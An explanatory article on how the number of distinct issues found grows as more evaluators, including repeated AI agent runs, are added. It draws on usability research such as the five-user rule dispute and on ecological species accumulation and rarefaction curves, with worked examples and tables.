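# How the number of distinct issues grows as more evaluators are added

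## Evaluators, distinct issues and the discovery curve

When several evaluators examine the same software, they produce different lists of issues. A few issues appear on almost every list, but many appear on only one. The combined list usually contains more distinct issues than the best single list, and each additional evaluator tends to add some, though fewer as the group grows. How the number of distinct issues depends on the number of evaluators is an old question in several fields, and it matters in practice because evaluators cost money.

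Suppose a team has reports from four evaluators on a new banking service and must decide whether to pay for a fifth. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) recommended adding evaluators as long as the new problems the next one is expected to find are worth more than that evaluator costs. In their worked examples, an extra evaluator costs $600, and finding one problem is worth $1,000 in a small in-house system and $15,000 in a system with many users. A fifth evaluator is therefore worth paying for if the expected number of new problems is above 0.6 in the small system or above 0.04 in the large one. This expected number is harder to estimate than the dollar figures.

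Nielsen and Landauer were writing about usability, where people test or inspect an interface to find what will trouble its users. Software inspection involves the same choice. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* describes several reviewers reading one document for defects, after which management must either order another inspection or pass the document on to the next stage of development. Ecologists face a similar question when they record species from traps or plots of ground and ask how many more another plot would add. The question arises even with identical AI evaluators, because a language model can return different findings from the same input. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) compares ten identical AI scans of the same code, and *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tools that look for security flaws, recommends cumulative results over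 repeated runs as the standard way to evaluate such tools.

### The terms

An **evaluator** is a person, a simulated user or one run of an AI agent that examines a system and reports issues. Ten runs of one agent with the same instructions count as ten evaluators. A **panel** is the group of evaluators whose findings a team pools, and *n* is its size. In Nielsen's usability procedure, described in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, each evaluator inspects the interface alone, and they compare notes only after everyone has finished, which keeps their evaluations independent.

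A **report** is one observation by one evaluator. Two evaluators often describe the same problem in different words, so a person or program has to decide which reports belong together. A **distinct issue** is a group of reports judged to describe the same problem, and it counts once however many reports it contains.

The definition of a distinct issue includes a judgement about when two comments make the same point, and there is more than one reasonable way to make it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split reviews of papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, into single claims and had a language model decide which claims matched. Their strict rule accepts only restatements, as when two reviewers complain that the authors do not discuss their model's limitations. Their loose rule also accepts the same point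 at another level of detail, so it treats an objection that the authors tested their method on a single task and a request for further tasks "such as defect detection" as one issue. Liu and colleagues built their list of issues from loose matches, and the strict rule would have given them a longer list from the same reviews.

The **detection probability** *p* is the chance that one evaluator reports a given issue. It depends on both the issue and the evaluator. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups of people the same printed dialogue from a telephone banking system and counted how many in each group found each of 16 problems. Of 19 usability specialists, 84% noticed that an error message came much too late, after the customer had keyed in the whole transfer, but only 11% noticed that the same message didn't explain how to correct the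 error. Among 31 computer science students with no usability training, the figures were 68% and 6%. About a third of the specialists, but none of the students, reported that the system used "enter" in one place and "press" in another. With only 31 students, we can't tell whether such students have no chance of reporting that problem or just a small one. **Reachable issues** are those that the kind of evaluator in use has at least some chance of reporting.

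Finally, the **discovery curve** is the graph of the number of distinct issues against the number of evaluators.

### The table behind the curve

Every discovery curve comes from a table showing which evaluators reported which issues. Suppose the team's four evaluators filed three reports each, and merging the twelve reports left six distinct issues, A to F. A cross in the table means that the evaluator in that row reported the issue in that column.

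| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Distinct issues so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | × | × | × | | | | 3 |
| Evaluator 2 | × | × | | × | | | 4 |
| Evaluator 3 | × | | × | | × | | 5 |
| Evaluator 4 | × | × | | | | × | 6 |
| Evaluators who reported it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The discovery curve in the last column is 3, 4, 5, 6. Each evaluator reported three issues. The first evaluator's were all new, and each later evaluator repeated two known issues and added one. If the team had taken the evaluators in the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the same reports would have given 3, 5, 6, 6, and the last evaluator would have added no new issues. Because the curve depends on the order, published curves usually average over many orders.

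The bottom row counts the evaluators who reported each issue. All four reported A, and three reported B. These make up the **head**, the few issues that most evaluators report. D, E and F make up the **tail**, the issues that hardly anyone reports. In real tables, the tail is often much longer than the head. C falls in between, and the exact boundary matters little. An issue that exactly one evaluator reported is a **singleton**. Q1 is the number of singletons, here three, and Q2 is the number of issues that exactly two evaluators reported, here one. The notation comes from ecology. Gotelli and Chao (2013) use it in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity* for a table of the same form, with species in place of issues and traps or plots in place of evaluators. They call the discovery curve the **species accumulation curve**.

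Dividing the bottom row by four gives a first estimate of each detection probability: 1 for A, ¾ for B and ¼ for D. These estimates are crude, and they omit any issue that nobody reported. An issue that one evaluator in twenty would notice has about an 81% chance of being missed by all four, so the banking service could have many such issues that don't appear in the table.

In the table, Evaluator 3 missed B, which everyone else found, and was the only one to find E. No evaluator's list contains another's. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) presents the same kind of table for two real panels, one of 77 magazine readers and one of 34 students, with the evaluators sorted from worst to best and the problems from hardest to easiest. Weak evaluators sometimes found hard problems, and strong ones sometimes missed easy ones. Pooling depends on these differences.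 If better evaluators always found everything that worse ones did, the best evaluator's list would include every problem the panel found, and it would make sense to find that person and use only them.

### Averaging scores and collecting issues

People also form panels for a different purpose, which is to score something. A conference, for example, asks reviewers to score a paper and takes the mean. Liu and colleagues treat this as an estimation problem. The target is the average score that all eligible reviewers would give the paper, and the mean from the few who read it is an estimate that depends on which reviewers were chosen. If the reviewers are drawn independently from the eligible pool, the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of their number, so four reviewers give half the error of one, and sixteen give a quarter.

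When a panel is scoring, a fifth reviewer who gives the same score as the first four is useful because the mean then rests on more evidence. When a panel is listing issues, a fifth evaluator who reports only A and B, which are already on the list, adds nothing to it, though the team may be more confident that A and B are real. A scoring panel treats differences between evaluators as noise and averages them out, whereas a panel that collects issues has more than one evaluator because different evaluators find different issues.

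*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) separates two aims for panels of AI agents, scoring and finding issues, and illustrates them with a single chatbot answer. Two simulated users, a chief technology officer and a student, have trouble getting into an account and receive the same generic troubleshooting guide. The officer gives it 0.4 out of 1 and complains that it ignored the error code in the question. The student gives it 0.8 and would have liked to know why the error happens. The scores average 0.6, but the comments raise two separate issues that can't be averaged, so a team that kept only the 0.6 would have lost both.

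Evaluators who think alike are a problem for both aims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines panels of language models that vote on the right label for a piece of text. The nine models made so many of the same mistakes that their votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. A shared mistake shifts the pooled verdict without producing any disagreement that would reveal it. On a panel that collects issues, similar evaluators tend to find the same issues, which the team can see as repeated crosses in the table, but they also tend to miss the same issues, and the team has no way to see those in the table.

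How many evaluators are enough depends on what the panel is for. A panel can be large enough to give a steady score and still miss a large share of the issues that few evaluators find.

### Reading an exponent

Growth is **sublinear** when the number of distinct issues rises by a smaller factor than the number of evaluators. In the table the panel grew from one to four and the issues from three to six, so four times the evaluators found twice the issues. A common way to summarize such a curve is to fit a power law,

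distinct issues = *a* × *n*^*b*.

The constant *a* is the fitted number of issues for a single evaluator, since *n*^*b* is 1 when *n* is 1. The **exponent** *b* describes how the number of distinct issues grows as evaluators are added. In discovery curves, *b* lies between 0, where all the lists are the same and the curve is flat, and 1, where no two lists overlap and every evaluator adds as many new issues as the first did.

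Multiplying the number of evaluators by some factor multiplies the number of distinct issues by that factor raised to the power *b*. Jung and Na measured an exponent *b* of 0.69 for their AI agents, so doubling such a panel multiplies the distinct issues by 2^0.69, or about 1.6. Doubling the issues requires multiplying the panel by 2^(1/0.69), or about 2.7. If ten evaluators found 40 issues, a team would need about 27 evaluators to find 80. The table below gives the same two factors for other exponents.

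| Exponent *b* | Doubling the panel multiplies the issues by | Doubling the issues multiplies the panel by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.69 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10.1 |

When the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the gain from doubling the panel (middle column) drops only from 1.4 to 1.2, but doubling the number of issues (right-hand column) takes ten times the evaluators instead of four. The exponent also doesn't show the height of the curve, which depends on *a*. A panel of experts and a panel of beginners could both have *b* = 0.69 while the experts found three times as many issues at every panel size.

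The **local exponent** between two points on the curve is the logarithm of the ratio of issues divided by the logarithm of the ratio of panel sizes. It is the slope between those points when both axes are logarithmic. For the four evaluators, it is log(6/3) / log(4/1), or 0.5. If a power law held exactly, the local exponent would be the same between any two panel sizes. On a real curve it may change with panel size, and then a single *b* describes only the range of sizes used in the fit.

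An exponent lets the team estimate how many issues a fifth evaluator would add. Going from four evaluators to five multiplies the panel by 1.25, and 1.25^0.5 is about 1.12, so the six issues should become about 6.7. If an issue is worth $1,000 and an evaluator costs $600, the extra 0.7 of an issue is worth slightly more than the fee. With Jung and Na's exponent of 0.69 instead of 0.5, the expected gain is a whole issue, which is worth well over the fee. But if someone on the team rereads the reports and decides that D and E are the same problem, the count drops to five issues, the local exponent falls to 0.37, and the expected gain is only 0.4 of an issue, which is worth less than the fee.

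## Why each added evaluator finds fewer new issues

Repeated reports bend the discovery curve, and how sharply they bend it depends on the detection probabilities of the issues.

### The expected number of distinct issues

Take one issue with detection probability *p*, and suppose the evaluators work independently, so that a miss by one of them leaves the next one's chance unchanged. One evaluator misses the issue with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* evaluators all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them reports it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Adding up these chances over every issue in the system, each with its own *p*, gives

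expected distinct issues = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

"Expected" here means the average over many panels of the same size. If a system has two issues, which each evaluator finds with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, two evaluators find 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94 issues on average.

The formula holds even if some issues tend to turn up together, because averages add whether or not the issues are related. It also holds if evaluators differ in skill, as long as the team draws them at random from a large pool. In that case, *p* is the average chance that a member of the pool reports the issue. The formula does assume that evaluators are independent, which may not be true if they confer or all come from one office.

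Evaluator *n* + 1 adds an issue only if the first *n* all missed it and the new one finds it, so the expected gain is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. Each further evaluator multiplies every issue's term in that sum by that issue's 1 − *p*, which is below 1 for any issue that an evaluator can find. The expected gain therefore shrinks with every addition, whatever the mix of probabilities. This happens even if later evaluators are just as alert and able as earlier ones, because the fifth reports as many issues as the first on average, but more of them are already on the list.

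The rule applies to averages, so a single run may not follow it. The banking team's curve rose by one issue with each evaluator after the first. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the same reports give 3, 4.33, 5.25 and 6 distinct issues, and the gains shrink from 1.33 to 0.92 to 0.75.

### How many evaluators it takes to catch one issue

A team may care about one kind of issue and want to know how many evaluators would catch it with confidence *c*. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to *c* and solving for *n* gives

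*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole evaluator.

| Detection probability | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 299 |

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so 90% confidence of finding an issue takes about 2.3/*p* evaluators. An issue that each evaluator is half as likely to find therefore needs about twice as many evaluators.

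MeasuringU's *Deriving a Problem Discovery Sample Size* (2008) applies this formula to the butterfly ballot, the confusing ballot layout used in Florida in the 2000 US presidential election. If one voter in ten had some trouble with the layout, a test with 22 users would have a 90% chance of revealing the problem at least once, and a test with five would have about a 41% chance. The one-in-ten rate was a guess, and a statistical analysis of voting in adjacent counties put the share of voters who failed to cast their intended vote at between 0.8% and 1.6%. At 1%, a test would need 230 users for the same 90% chance, and a test with five would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem.

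### One probability for every issue

Nobody knows the separate probabilities before an evaluation. Usability researchers simplified the problem by giving every issue the same one. With *N* issues in the system, the expected count becomes

distinct issues = *N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

In this **equal-probability model**, each evaluator finds the same fraction *p* of the remaining issues. If *p* is 0.31, the first evaluator finds 31% of the issues, the second finds 31% of the remaining 69%, or 21% of the total, and the third adds 15%. James Lewis of IBM proposed a very similar formula in 1982, and Robert Virzi presented the same idea with data in papers from 1990 and 1992.

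*The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) describes Virzi's method. In one test, 20 undergraduates used an electronic calendar and found 40 problems. In another, 12 members of the public used a voicemail system and found 13 problems. Virzi then drew random groups of two, three, four and more participants from each test and counted the distinct problems each group had found. On average, four or five participants found about 80% of the problems that the full set had found. Virzi also reported that severe problems tended to come up sooner than minor ones.

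The 80% is a share of the problems that 12 or 20 people found, so it leaves out any that all of them missed. If one user in fifty would run into a certain problem, there is a two-in-three chance that none of 20 users will. The resampled curve also has to reach 100% when the group includes every participant, even if the system has many problems left. Resampling does show how quickly a smaller group's total approaches the full group's, but the full group may have missed many problems.

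Nielsen and Landauer tried the model on eleven interfaces. Users had tested five of them, and evaluators had inspected the other six against a list of usability principles. Three separate groups had evaluated one of the inspected systems, which made thirteen datasets. For each dataset, Nielsen and Landauer fitted *N* and *p* to the observed curve for panels of one to fifteen, and in most cases the fit was very good. The fitted values of *p* averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.12, for a package of office programs, to 0.58, for a telephone banking system inspected by specialists in both usability and that kind of interface.

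The well-known advice to test with five users is based on that mean. With *p* at 0.31, five users find 1 − 0.69^5 of the problems, or about 84%. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, rounded this to 85% and said that the best results come from testing no more than five users at a time. The same curve puts 15 users at more than 99%, but Nielsen advised teams that could afford 15 to run three tests of five, with a redesign after each. The second test would show whether the fixes worked, find most of the original problems that the first had missed, and reveal any that the redesign had introduced. The advice assumes that the users are comparable people who use the site in fairly similar ways. For a site with two distinct groups, such as children and parents, Nielsen recommended three or four users from each.

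The individual rates varied widely around the average. At a rate of 0.12, five users find 47% of the problems, and finding 85% takes 15 users. At 0.58, five evaluators find 99%, and three are enough to find 85%. Nielsen and Landauer expected the rate to depend on the system, the method, the skill of the people involved and the stage of the design, since an early draft has more obvious faults than a polished version.

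Nielsen and Landauer also used the mean rate to work out how many evaluators are worth paying for. Their medium-sized project has 41 problems and a fixed inspection cost of $4,000. Each problem found is again worth $15,000, and each evaluator costs $600. The sixteenth evaluator should find about 0.049 of a new problem, worth some $730, and the seventeenth about 0.034, worth some $500, so adding evaluators pays off up to the sixteenth. But the benefit per dollar is highest at about four evaluators, where the benefits are some 74 times the costs, against 45 times at sixteen. Nielsen and Landauer took four as a rough guide for designs that go through several versions, because finding every fault in a version that will soon change is poor value. When they added a redesign cost of $20,000 per version, the number of evaluators with the highest benefit per dollar rose to about eight.

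### What an average rate hides

The office package was the only system whose fitted total was clearly higher than the observed one. Fifteen users revealed 145 problems, and the fitted total was 166. Nielsen and Landauer thought the higher total reasonable because 76 of the 145 problems had affected only one user.

Those 76 singletons also let us check the assumption of equal probabilities. If the package had 166 problems and each user had a 0.12 chance of revealing any one of them, 15 users should have revealed about 142 problems, close to the actual 145. But only about 50 of them should have been singletons. The fitted curve nearly matched the total but substantially underestimated the singletons, as one would expect if some problems were much easier to find than others. A close fit to the discovery curve is therefore weak evidence that the issues have similar probabilities.

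A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system has 100 issues, of which 5 have a detection probability of 0.6, 15 have 0.2, and 80 have 0.02. One evaluator finds 7.6 issues on average, so the mean probability is 0.076. The table gives the expected number of issues found from each group and in total. The last column gives the expected total if all 100 issues had the mean probability.

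| Evaluators | 5 issues at 0.6 | 15 issues at 0.2 | 80 issues at 0.02 | All 100 issues | All 100 issues at 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 29.4 | 46.9 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 14.6 | 22.1 | 41.7 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 38.1 | 58.1 | 92.0 |

The two totals start from the same point and diverge immediately. Finding 85 of the issues takes 83 evaluators if the probabilities are unequal and 24 if they are equal.

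In both cases, 32 evaluators file about 243 reports, so the gap comes from how those reports are distributed among the issues. With unequal probabilities, 96 of them concern the five easiest issues, which the first few evaluators have already found. Fewer reports are repeats when the probabilities are equal, because the reports are spread about evenly across the issues.

The remaining issues get harder to find as evaluators are added. At the start, the mean probability that an evaluator finds a given issue is 0.076. The first evaluators find mostly easy issues, so the mean among the rest falls to 0.035 after four evaluators and 0.021 after sixteen. The equal-probability model keeps it at 0.076, as if the remaining issues were no harder to find than the first ones. For any set of unequal probabilities and any panel of two or more, the equal-probability model with the same mean overestimates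 the number of issues found. This is because (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that all *n* evaluators miss an issue, is a convex function of *p*, so its average is at least its value at the average *p*.

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they justified using a single rate by treating the finding of each problem as a Poisson process, a standard model of events that occur at random at a steady rate. Two such processes added together form another whose rate is the sum of the two. If evaluators average 0.6 reports each of one issue and 0.02 of another, they average 0.62 reports each of the two combined. But that total includes repeat reports, which a discovery curve leaves out. Once someone has reported the easy issue, further reports of it add nothing to the count of distinct issues, and only the hard one is left to find.

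A fitted rate near 0.31, the average from the eleven interfaces, does not show that most of a system's issues are easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer give a shortcut for use after only two evaluators, which estimates the rate as 2 minus the ratio of the problems found by two evaluators to those found by one. In the invented system in the table, one evaluator finds 7.6 issues on average and two find 12.8, so the estimated rate is 0.32. The matching estimate of the total is 24 issues, of which five evaluators should find 85%. The system has 100 issues, and five evaluators find about 23. Nielsen and Landauer warn that estimates from two or three evaluators vary widely, but the two inputs here are exact averages, so the whole error comes from assuming that every issue is equally likely to be found.

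Estimating *p* from a small panel's reports makes the problem worse because, as MeasuringU points out, small samples tend to inflate the estimate. The issues missing from the table are mostly hard to find, so leaving them out raises the average. In the banking table, 12 of the 24 cells have crosses, so the average is 0.5. At that rate, four evaluators would already have found 94% of the issues, and a fifth would add only 0.2 of an issue, worth $200, which is less than the $600 fee. Yet the fourth evaluator added 0.75 of an issue on average across all possible orders of the evaluators.

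A slower curve can justify using more evaluators. In the invented system, the 33rd evaluator adds 0.84 of an issue on average. If every issue had the mean probability of being found, the 33rd would add only 0.61, because fewer issues would be left to find. At the prices of Nielsen and Landauer's medium project, each added evaluator would be worth the cost up to the 183rd, compared with the 67th if the probabilities were equal. That calculation assumes that an issue one evaluator in fifty would notice is worth as much as one that most would notice, and many teams would disagree.

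### The dispute over five users

For several years practitioners treated five users as a reliable guideline. In 2001 Jared Spool and Will Schroeder published a short paper on website tests, in whose title they called five users "nowhere near enough". They had watched 49 people use four websites, including music and video shops, and recorded 378 problems. On one site the first five users revealed only 35% of the problems.

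*Eight is Not Enough*, an article by Perfetti from Spool's firm, describes such a test at an online music shop. The firm recruited people who already bought music online, asked them to list CDs they wanted, and gave them money to buy the CDs. Eighteen users ran into 247 obstacles to a purchase. Each user revealed more than five new obstacles, and some serious ones first appeared late in the testing. The firm estimated that the site had over 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests.

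On that estimate, 18 users had found about 41% of the problems. The equal-probability model gives the same share with a detection rate of about 0.03, a tenth of the usual 0.31. Perfetti's explanation is that no two shoppers looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way, whereas earlier studies had tested software that kept users to a limited set of activities. When tasks are open, the chance of detecting a problem depends partly on how many users reach the faulty page. If one shopper in ten opens the page for gift vouchers and a third of those get stuck there, the detection probability is about 0.03, however bad the page is for the people who open it. The result is a reason for caution about large sites, but the 35% comes from one group of users in the order they happened to arrive. Fox notes that Spool and Schroeder, unlike Virzi, did not average over random groups.

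Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, showed how much the issues found can depend on which users are in the group. She tested 60 users on a weekly time-sheet system and drew random groups from them. UXmatters' *How to Determine the Right Number of Participants for Usability Studies* (2016) reprints the results, where 100% means all the issues that the 60 users revealed.

| Users in the group | Lowest share found | Mean share found |
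|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

The mean for Faulkner's groups of five almost exactly matched Nielsen's figure, but individual groups ranged from 55% to 99%. The expected count is an average over many groups, so it doesn't show how far the one group a team tests may fall short. Adding five more users raised the mean by only nine percentage points but raised the lowest result by 27, so much of the benefit of a larger group was a lower risk of a poor result.

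The lowest share for groups of five is the worst result among 100 random draws from one test of one product, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum for other groups or products. The range narrows further down the table partly because large groups drawn from the same 60 people share many members. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, add that other researchers can't examine Faulkner's raw data, and that the study never linked the spread to the average detection probability. They also trace the study's influence on the US Food and Drug Administration, whose 2011 draft guidance on testing medical devices recommended 15 users, enough to find at least 90% of the problems and 97% on average. Those are Faulkner's figures for the time-sheet system, and they would be lower for a device whose problems are harder to find.

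Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, also objected to the formula itself, arguing that it makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences in problem discovery and that people who apply it assume too high a discovery rate. In their data the formula held for simple counts of problems, but it could have been highly misleading once they considered the problems' frequency and severity. When a team picks users at random, differences in how much each user reveals make a single group's result less predictable, as Faulkner's groups showed, but don't change the expected count. Differences in how likely each problem is to be found do lower the expected count, and adding users doesn't restore the equal-probability curve.

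Researchers kept testing with five users despite both objections. Borsci and colleagues looked at fifty works from 2001 to 2009 that cited Nielsen and Landauer, and found that 31 adopted the five-user rule and 19 criticized it. Many of the 31 acknowledged the rule's limits but used it anyway. Eleven of the fifty works came from outside the study of human-computer interaction, in fields such as healthcare and car design, and nine of those adopted the rule.

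The more careful defenders of the formula no longer claim that five users find 85% of all problems. Sauro's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* limits the claim to problems that affect at least 31% of users, provided that the users and tasks stay the same and the tasks have clear goals. Users told to add a particular television to a shopping cart all see the same pages, whereas users told to look around the site may not. Sauro adds that even after 37 users a team will keep seeing new problems, most of which affect fewer than 5% of users. MeasuringU's *Sample Size in Usability Studies* (2019), which draws on seven tests with between 18 and 50 participants each, concludes that five users will reveal most of the common problems.

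With that restriction, the claim no longer depends on equal probabilities. A problem that affects 31% of users has an 84% chance of appearing in a test with five of them, whatever other problems the system has, and a more common problem has a better chance. In *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies*, Lewis and Sauro therefore advise teams to decide how rare a problem they need to catch and how sure they want to be of catching it, then calculate the number of users from those two choices. They consider a probability of 0.31 a reasonable starting point but suggest 0.20, 0.10 or even 0.05 where uncommon problems matter.

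The restricted claim does not specify how many problems fall below the stated frequency, which is what the critics had measured. In the invented system with 100 issues, only five have a detection probability above 0.31. Five evaluators find nearly all of these, as Sauro's rule implies, but miss about 77 of the other 95.

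## Species accumulation curves in ecology

Ecologists surveying a forest face much the same problem as usability teams. They soon find the common species, but rare ones keep turning up for as long as they look, and they can't directly observe how many they have yet to find.

*Estimating terrestrial biodiversity through extrapolation* (Colwell and Coddington, 1994) defines a species accumulation curve as a plot of the number of species found so far in an area against the effort spent finding them. The most direct measure of effort is the number of individual animals or plants examined. Collectors often stop counting specimens of a species they already have, so ecologists also measure effort in traps and days, square metres of ground, amounts of soil or hours of observation. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting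 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods, belonging to 6,144 species, from less than half a hectare of rain forest.

The specimens alone are a poor guide to when a survey can stop. Colwell and Coddington imagine a collector who wants 20 specimens of every leaf beetle species at a site. Even after a long search, many species will have fewer than 20 specimens and some will have only one. This is also true much earlier in the search, so the collector can't tell from singletons how close the search is to complete. The accumulation curve is more useful, because if the last fifty traps added as many new species as the fifty before them, many species probably remain undiscovered.

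### Few common species, many rare ones

The shape of the curve depends on the abundance distribution, which describes how many species are common and how many are rare. *Tropical rain forest conservation and the twin challenges of diversity and rarity* (Hubbell, 2013) reports a 1982 census of a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which counted about 242,000 trees and shrubs of 306 species. The nine most common species made up half of the plants, and the rarest 153 made up 0.6%. A random sample of 1,000 plants would therefore include about 500 from those nine species and about six from the rarest 153.

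Other tropical forests are similar. In *Consistent patterns of common species across tropical tree communities*, Cooper, Lewis and colleagues (2024) used records of about a million trees to estimate that 2.2% of the tree species in Africa, 2.2% in Amazonia and 2.3% in Southeast Asia account for half of each region's trees. The banking table has the same head and tail on a much smaller scale.

If the individuals of each species turn up at random and at a steady rate, the abundance distribution and the accumulation curve contain the same information. Li and Li (2020), in *Species Abundance Distribution and Species Accumulation Curve*, prove that the whole expected curve determines the distribution, and that the distribution and the expected species count at one moment determine the whole curve. A real survey provides only the beginning of the curve, which the rarest species hardly affect.

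### Averaging over every order

As the banking table showed, a curve drawn from one order of samples depends partly on chance. Colwell and Coddington met the same problem with 121 soil samples from a hectare of Costa Rican forest, in which seeds of 34 plant species germinated. The researchers had collected all the samples at once, so no order was more correct than any other. Colwell and Coddington shuffled the samples 100 times, drew a curve for each order and averaged the curves. The averages hardly changed after about 20 shuffles.

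For the banking team's four evaluators, we can calculate the average exactly by listing every possible panel of each size.

| Panel size | Distinct issues found by each possible panel | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

This gives the same result as averaging over all 24 orders, because each pair of evaluators comes first in the same number of orders, and so does each group of three.

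Listing the panels soon becomes impractical, since 32 evaluators can form about 600 million different panels of 16. A formula avoids the list. If *k* of *N* evaluators reported an issue, the chance that a random panel of *n* misses it is the number of panels made up entirely of the other *N* − *k* evaluators, divided by the number of all panels of that size:

chance of missing the issue = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

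where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *N*. Subtracting this chance from 1 for each issue and adding up the results gives the average count. Take panels of two from the banking table. Every pair finds A and B. Only one pair out of six misses C, so C contributes 5/6. Three of the six pairs miss D, which contributes 1/2, and the same goes for E and F. The total is 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 3/2, or 4.33.

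Ecologists call this averaging **rarefaction**. *Quantifying biodiversity* (Gotelli and Colwell, 2001) describes the smooth rarefaction curve as the expected value of the jagged accumulation curve across different sample orders. It also notes that an accumulation curve grows to the right as a survey adds samples, whereas a rarefaction curve starts from the complete set and works back to smaller ones. A rarefaction curve from four evaluators therefore can't show what a fifth would find, and it still depends on which four happened to take part.

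Jung and Na had a coordinating program rank their 32 AI agents by how well they suited each task, and a panel of *n* consisted of the top *n*. They did not average over orders, so their curve describes a panel that adds its most suitable members first. It may rise faster at the start than the curve for an average panel, and its exponent may differ too.

### Counting individuals or counting samples

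Sanders (1968), in *Marine benthic diversity*, used rarefaction to compare clams and bristle worms from soft sea beds at different latitudes and depths. Because a larger collection would contain more species even if the sea beds were equally diverse, Sanders reduced all the collections to the size of the smallest. If the smallest collection has 200 animals and another has 1,000, the method estimates how many species 200 animals drawn at random from the larger one would include. According to Gotelli and Colwell, the principle was sound but Sanders derived the formula incorrectly, and other researchers corrected it in the 1970s. The corrected version is the formula above, with *N* as the number of animals in the collection and *k* as the number belonging to one species.

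The method is still in use. Cooper and colleagues had far more data from Amazonia than from Southeast Asia, so they drew plots at random until each region's sample had about 77,587 trees. The samples contained 1,132 species in Africa, 2,565 in Amazonia and 2,585 in Southeast Asia. A difference in the number of trees therefore can't explain Africa's lower count.

Cooper and colleagues drew whole plots instead of single trees. Trees of the same species often grow close together, so fifty trees from one plot usually belong to fewer species than fifty trees from all over the forest. For the same number of individuals, a curve built from whole samples therefore nearly always lies below one built from individuals.

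The choice of unit, samples or individuals, can reverse a comparison. Gotelli and Colwell describe an experiment in which researchers disturbed artificial surfaces in streams and then counted the invertebrates living on them. The disturbed surfaces had fewer kinds of animal per sample than the undisturbed ones. For a fixed number of animals, however, they had more kinds under all eight patterns of disturbance. Disturbance reduces the number of animals, so each sample from a disturbed surface had fewer animals in which to find different kinds.

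Panels of evaluators require the same choice of unit. A team that pays per evaluator should plot issues against evaluators. A team limited mainly by the time it spends reading and checking reports should plot issues against reports, because a panel that files many reports can seem productive per evaluator even when most of those reports are duplicates.

The two curves for the banking table differ in the opposite direction from those for trees. Three reports drawn at random from the twelve cover 2.57 distinct issues on average, whereas any one evaluator's three reports cover 3. This is because each evaluator listed an issue only once, while reports drawn at random can repeat an issue. If an AI agent logged the same complaint at every turn of a conversation, its reports would be clumped by issue, much as trees are clumped by species.

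### Four curves through the same points

To predict what further effort would find, ecologists fit an equation to the curve and extend it. Colwell and Coddington review four common choices.

| Curve | Distinct species after *n* samples | Levels off? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative exponential | *S* × (1 − e^(−*Kn*)) | Yes, at *S* |
| Michaelis–Menten | *S* × *n* / (*B* + *n*) | Yes, at *S* |
| Logarithmic | *a* + *c* × ln *n* | No |
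| Power | *a* × *n*^*b* | No |

The negative exponential is the equal-probability model with *K* equal to −ln(1 − *p*), so the formula behind the five-user rule is one of ecologists' standard curves. The Michaelis–Menten curve comes from enzyme chemistry, and its constant *B* is the number of samples that finds half the species. The curve approaches its ceiling much more slowly than the negative exponential. Finding 90% of the species takes nine times as many samples as finding half on the Michaelis–Menten curve, but only 3.3 times as many on the negative exponential. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of effort adds the same number of species, while on the power curve each doubling multiplies the count by the same factor.

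These equations can fit the data about equally well and still give very different predictions beyond it. The invented system with 100 issues shows this, because its true curve is known. In the table below, each equation passes exactly through the true values for 4 and 16 evaluators.

| Evaluators | True expected count | Negative exponential | Michaelis–Menten | Logarithmic | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
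| 4 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 28.8 |
| 16 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
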